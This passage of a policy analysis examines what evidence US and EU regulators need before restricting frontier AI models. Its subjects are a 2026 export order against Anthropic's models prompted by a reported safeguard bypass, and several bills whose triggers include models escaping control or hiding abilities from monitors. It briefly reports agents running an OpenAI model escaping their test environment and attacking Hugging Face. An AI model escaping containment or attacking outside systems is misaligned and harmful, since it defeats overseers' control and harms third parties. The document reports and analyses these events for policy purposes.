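The more often testers find such flaws in well-protected models, the less Amazon's discovery supports this fear. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses. Suppose skilled testers find one in every badly protected model and in 95% of well-protected ones. A regulator who had put the chance that Fable's safeguards were dangerously weak at 20% should then raise it only to about 21% on learning of the bypass. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence if testers seldom find one in a well-protected model.

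### A weakness common to the class

The R Street Institute objects that the same bypass worked on GPT-5.5, on which the government imposed no controls. If so, the bypass is evidence of a weakness in frontier models as a class. It might support a rule for all of them, such as a duty to fix reported bypasses within a set time, but it can't by itself explain an order against one company.

Nolan reports that an official gave Axios a further reason. The government did not think other models on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. Any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

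This reason is coherent because, if two models' safeguards are equally easy to bypass, the more capable model is more dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Nearly 80 security specialists replied in an open letter, quoted by Bracy, that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. But that reply doesn't cover the ability to turn flaws into attacks, which is where Kahn thinks Mythos differs.

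The official's reason would be easier to accept if the government had published its threshold, or at least a comparison of the leading models. Without either, outsiders can't rule out a worse explanation, that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might have similar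 flaws.

Four members of Congress from both parties made a similar request in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the department's "evidentiary thresholds" and the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

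### Who had checked the evidence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for that assessment. He also said that no other department had needed to review the order.

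CAISI could probably have judged the dispute better than anyone else in the government. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that it has carried out more than 40 evaluations, though it has only about 30 staff. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it isn't neutral in a dispute between that department and a company. It also hasn't clearly backed the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

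Officials may change their minds when new evidence arrives, and Amazon's report was new, but it came from a company with its own interests. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor and objects that its private report led to a shutdown without independent validation. In *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) doubts that Amazon acted for commercial advantage, since it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. He still wants to know what Jassy told officials and how he compared Anthropic's models with others. A court would normally let the accused company question the witness about these matters.

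### The legal doubts

Export controls are poorly suited to restricting a chatbot, because the model isn't sent abroad. When someone in Canada asks Fable a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer is sent. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the department's export rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

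The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its stated grounds. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But his letter covered foreign nationals from every country, and he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

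Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority plausible. The rules define controlled technology to include information needed to develop or use certain items, such as software for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might contain such information. But he thinks the government would then have to justify a ban on all foreign access as preventive, because Fable's safeguards can't reliably block those answers. On this theory, the legal question depends on the disputed facts, so the quality of the evidence matters even for an order based on national security.

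An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and so never asked a judge to examine the evidence. Negotiating may have been the quickest way to get its models back, but it left other developers without a ruling to rely on.

### The national-security defence

The order is easier to defend as an emergency measure. Mayer Brown calls its worldwide scope unprecedented but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use the models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, though it fiercely criticizes the administration. Officials also can't publish a working bypass without helping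 attackers, and they may have only hours to act if a hostile state is already using it.

Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had used Amazon's method, and officials may have had this in mind when they issued the order. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. If officials had good evidence for it, a suspension of a few days would have been reasonable, even if the suspicion later proved wrong.

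The government can also point out that, during the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. But the benefit is uncertain, because Anthropic considered the method nearly harmless and the filter also stops more legitimate programming requests.

An emergency doesn't explain why the government needed such a broad order. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that officials should have told Anthropic about the flaw in confidence, given it a fixed period to make repairs, and escalated only if the repairs failed. She points out that the later release of Mythos 5 to vetted institutions shows a narrower restriction was possible. Sacks would reply that officials did ask for a repair and Anthropic refused. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had just 90 minutes to withdraw the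 model and heard nothing about a national security threat beforehand.

Maldonado would also make the government show that an ability isn't already available in foreign or openly downloadable models before it restricts an American one. Whether the order passes that test depends on how officials define the ability. If the ability is finding the weaknesses in Amazon's report, the order fails, since Kimi K2.7 found them too. If the ability is carrying out a complete attack unaided, the order might pass, because Kahn saw no sign in early July that any openly downloadable model could do that. Officials would then have to show that Amazon's method gave users access to that ability.

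Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout. In an emergency, a new agency would spend 72 hours checking a reported flaw and could then impose a temporary restriction. The restriction would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated finding and a written decision within 30 days. He would normally answer a narrow bypass with repair and monitoring, and keep emergency orders for acute threats. This seems sensible because officials could act quickly in an emergency but could not keep a restriction in place without confirming the evidence.

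### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been discussing the release with the government since before the order against Anthropic. On June 26 it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it limited access at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

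No public report of a flaw in GPT-5.6 preceded the request. Officials had seen what the model could do, so they weren't acting on a base rate alone. OpenAI reported that the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. It also reported that Sol had not produced a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers under the conditions tested. The request therefore looks like a precaution about models above a certain level of capability. That fits the official's claim that future models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government, and is some evidence against the theory that only Anthropic would face restrictions.

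The clearance did not prove safety. Three days later, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were being tested with some safeguards switched off, so a review of how customers might use the model could easily have missed the problem.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

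### A framework nobody outside can read

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. But in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

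Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), he writes that the public doesn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration quoted by Kahn, made a similar complaint in June that AI now needs a licence but the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Conner worries partly that a president could abuse the system by holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or by giving one political party early access. Several bills drafted since would put the power to block a model into law.

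The framework may well be based on good evidence, because the executive order calls for tests of individual models, and officials could learn more from those than from any base rate. But outsiders can't check whether the tests detect dangerous models, whether officials apply the same threshold to every company, or whether a bad result leads to a repair or a ban. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, the government could publish which models must take the test and what counts as failing it.

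## What AI laws and bills accept as enough evidence

The European Union and three American states have laws that regulate frontier developers without requiring evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Since the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, members of Congress have written bills that go further but differ on what officials must show before stopping a release. None had become law by early December 2026.

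### Computing power as a trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

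A developer can rebut the presumption, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but it has to prove lower capability rather than safety. A company with a very capable model and excellent safeguards would therefore have trouble rebutting the presumption, while a company with a mediocre and careless model might not. The comparison also changes as other models improve, so a developer that can't rebut the presumption this year may be able to do so in two years without having made its model any safer. That is tolerable when failing to rebut the presumption means having to test and report, but it would be a strange way to decide which models to ban.

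California's SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It originally had a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. In March 2026 the state replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold.

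Suppose the company with the untested model trained it with 3 × 10^25 operations. European regulators would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would apply because the model would be too small. If the company had used four times as much computing, the state laws would apply, and the company couldn't avoid them by showing that the model was harmless.

The Biden administration introduced the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, so there was no base rate of dangerous models above it to derive it from. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure. Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will probably be unremarkable by then, while some distilled models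 that inherit dangerous abilities from larger ones will fall below it.

A crude threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in a ban, and disclosure laws are partly meant to replace crude thresholds with something better. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, officials check what the companies say, and legislators can use the results to write later laws. Ziosi says this approach has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks. The approach depends on officials' checks, and Ziosi thinks California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

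### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft proposed only a voluntary federal program for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties, all with generic triggers based on computation, spending and revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases it. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion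 in revenue must also give a licensed independent verifier continuing access to its records.

The bill requires the verifier to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is the expected loss calculation from the precautionary argument, and it raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened.

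The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

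The definition includes a test of marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer couldn't claim this exception on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, so companies could not each be exempted for adding only a little to the risk from existing models.

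An order based only on other companies' models would be hard to defend under this text, because the Secretary must state the factual basis of the finding in writing and the order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the risk. But the standard is lower than the word "imminent" suggests, since the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe can be unlikely or years away.

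Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being able to help novices make a biological weapon, and 1 in 200 models with that ability would lead to an attack. The chance of an attack is then

0.4 × 1/200 = 1/500.

The bill doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether a 1 in 500 risk qualifies. If it does, a base rate and a forecast could supply much of the case for an order, but the Secretary would also need some evidence about the specific model.

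The bill also requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks. In that case, officials must apply those methods to the developer's model before making the finding. This gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any.

In an emergency the Secretary could act even sooner. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing. There it can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is an improvement on June, when Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and take 30 days to decide, and meanwhile no court can review the order unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. The June controls lasted 18 days, so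 a similar order could end before any judge saw the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. A court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

One clause does allow a model to be restricted without a finding about that model. Unless a suspension order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by modifying the suspended one, and any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This is a base-rate argument with a very narrow reference class, the new model's parent. It stops a developer from evading an order by making a trivial change to the model and renaming it. Yet closely related models can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. The presumption is at least rebuttable, because a developer could ask the Secretary to lift the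 order for the newer model, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The biggest reported change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text would have barred states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets.

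### Orders that have to wait for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or switch them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

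The duty to keep a kill switch depends on general thresholds of $100 million worth of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue from systems trained at that scale. An order to use the switch requires an actual incident in which the system unintentionally killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage, interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escaped control.

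These thresholds are lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and three of the four kinds of incident need not harm anybody. But even a well-supported prediction would not be enough for an order. If government scientists watched a model guide a novice through the steps of making a biological weapon in a laboratory, the department would still have to wait for an incident outside the laboratory. Waiting for that certainty carries a serious risk, because the first incident might be the catastrophe.

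The bill may not cover the kind of incident that drew attention to it. Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment. But the bill's definition excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The department could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and a court might agree.

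After an incident, the developer has less protection than under the FRONTIER Act. It has 48 hours to appeal, and the appeal goes to the same department. The order also has no fixed end date, so evidence that a model was once dangerous could keep it switched off long after the developer has repaired it.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of a package announced with a call for oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Independent organizations, not government staff, would examine the models.

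Such a licence starts from a generic argument, since it keeps every advanced model off the market until someone has examined it. How strict it is depends on who bears the burden of proof when the examination is inconclusive. If the regulator does, the licence in effect only delays a model's release until testing is done.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before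 their systems go into wide use, which puts the burden of proof on developers. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which seems to put the burden more on the government.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills but criticize its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model but would lack most of the testing program meant to inform that decision.

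The draft also contains a restriction that needs no evidence about any model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing new models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the next model's abilities applies before that model exists, so officials can't test the model first. They have to justify the limit with theory about what happens when AI systems build their successors, supported by whatever they have learned from earlier models.

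The core rule of an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to take federal tests but not to pass them. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in the testing. The developer would also have to give officials whatever they requested, including the model's code and weights, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

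### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest demand for proof about the particular model is in a confidential bill that Anthropic, itself a developer, had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the bill on October 16, 2026. As in the FRONTIER Act, the risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

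The main difference is that a judge would decide whether to stop a model. Independent evaluators would examine developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia. Neither Commerce nor any other department or agency could suspend the model itself.

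Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Amodei's June essay left unclear whether an inconclusive test should count against the developer, but the draft would count it against the government. Commerce could not make its case with a base rate of four in ten alone, and even an evaluator's finding that a model was dangerous would be only one piece of evidence.

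#### The critics' case

Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Much of his criticism concerns where Commerce would get its evidence. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Lax audits would be a serious problem because the bill requires so much proof. The department would rarely have enough evidence to seek a court order, and the absence of orders would look like evidence that the models are safe.

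Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge is required to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. A judge would be unlikely to overlook the second harm, since the petition would be about it. But judges normally weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to grant an injunction. If Congress mentioned only the harm of blocking a model, a developer's lawyers would argue that Congress meant that harm to count for more.

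The requirement that a risk be imminent may matter more than the weighing. In the earlier example, a ban costs $10 billion and an attack would cause $10 trillion in harm. At a risk of 1 in 500, the expected loss is $20 billion, so a fully effective ban is worth twice its cost. But a judge who had to find that an attack was imminent would probably refuse the order, because an attack would be very unlikely. The draft therefore excludes most cases for which people make the precautionary argument.

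A court order can also come too late. A federal judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, but only if the government has its evidence ready. If the developer publishes the model's weights before the judge acts, no order can recall them.

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, says that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Without such a system, only another act of Congress could correct a standard of evidence that turned out to be too high.

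#### The case for a judge

The best argument for the draft comes from the June order against Anthropic, which was based on evidence that officials never published. A judge would have made them present it, in a closed hearing if necessary, and Anthropic could have responded. Hashim attributes the draft to the company's experience with a "capricious" executive branch, though he thinks it protects Anthropic to the public's detriment.

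A judge is also more independent than the hearing officer in the FRONTIER Act, whom the Secretary may choose. If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, the government may need something like this procedure anyway, as film censors did after *Freedman v. Maryland*.

The judge could still consider the government's experts. Few judges know how to compare two conflicting reports on a model's hacking ability, and Judge Bazelon's warning about judges who review science without scientific training applies here too. The judge could appoint a neutral expert, but would then be relying on that expert instead of the department's. A better bill might let Commerce restrict a model for a few days while the department prepared its case, as in Rasser's proposal. Commerce would then have to convince a judge who weighed the harms on both sides, so Anthropic would still have had its hearing in June.

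An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" and reflected proposals the company had been making since June. Hashim grants that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including companies' security and the handling of models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections, but he did not promise to change the part about the judge.

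### How the measures compare

The table separates duties from orders, since the same bill often treats them differently.

| Measure | Trigger | Generic or model-specific | Who bears the burden | How the developer can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, testing and reporting | More than 10^25 operations | Generic | Developer, to rebut the presumption | Show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones |
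| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for high revenue | Generic | Nobody has to prove danger | Stay below the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (July), reports and audits | More than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for high spending and revenue | Generic | Nobody has to prove danger | Stay below the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model-specific, but extends to derived models | Commerce Secretary | Remove the risk or win the hearing |
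| Kill Switch Act, orders | An incident outside testing | Model-specific | Homeland Security must point to an incident | Appeal within 48 hours |
| S. 2938, federal testing | More than 10^26 operations | Generic | Developer must cooperate | Take part in the tests |
| MONITOR Act, approval | Release of an advanced model | Generic | Developer must obtain approval | Get the approval |
| SAFE AI draft, standards | Release or internal use of a frontier model | Generic | Developer must meet the standards | Meet them |
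| SAFE AI draft, limits on growth | Development of frontier models | Generic | Nobody has to prove danger | Stay within the limits |
| Anthropic's draft, court orders | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Model-specific | Commerce, before a judge | Defeat the petition |

Lawmakers mostly accept generic grounds for requiring a company to disclose, test or prepare, but they want a finding about a particular model before shutting it down. Even the federal executive has begun to impose such requirements on generic grounds. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

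The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft are exceptions to this pattern, because both would keep a model off the market until it has passed an assessment. The draft's limits on growth depart further from the pattern, since a company couldn't avoid them by showing that its next model would be safe. TechSpot mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that goes further still. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and developers who ignored the ban could face 20 years in prison. A base rate can't support this ban, because nobody has released a superintelligent model from which to calculate one.

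None of these measures uses a measured base rate as its trigger. They use computing power, money or a finding of risk, and leave whoever writes the rules to judge how often models are dangerous. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would require an official to review every two years whether its thresholds cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The obvious evidence for that review would be a count of how many models above and below the thresholds had proved dangerous. But the bill lets the official only raise the thresholds, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If smaller models proved dangerous too, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.
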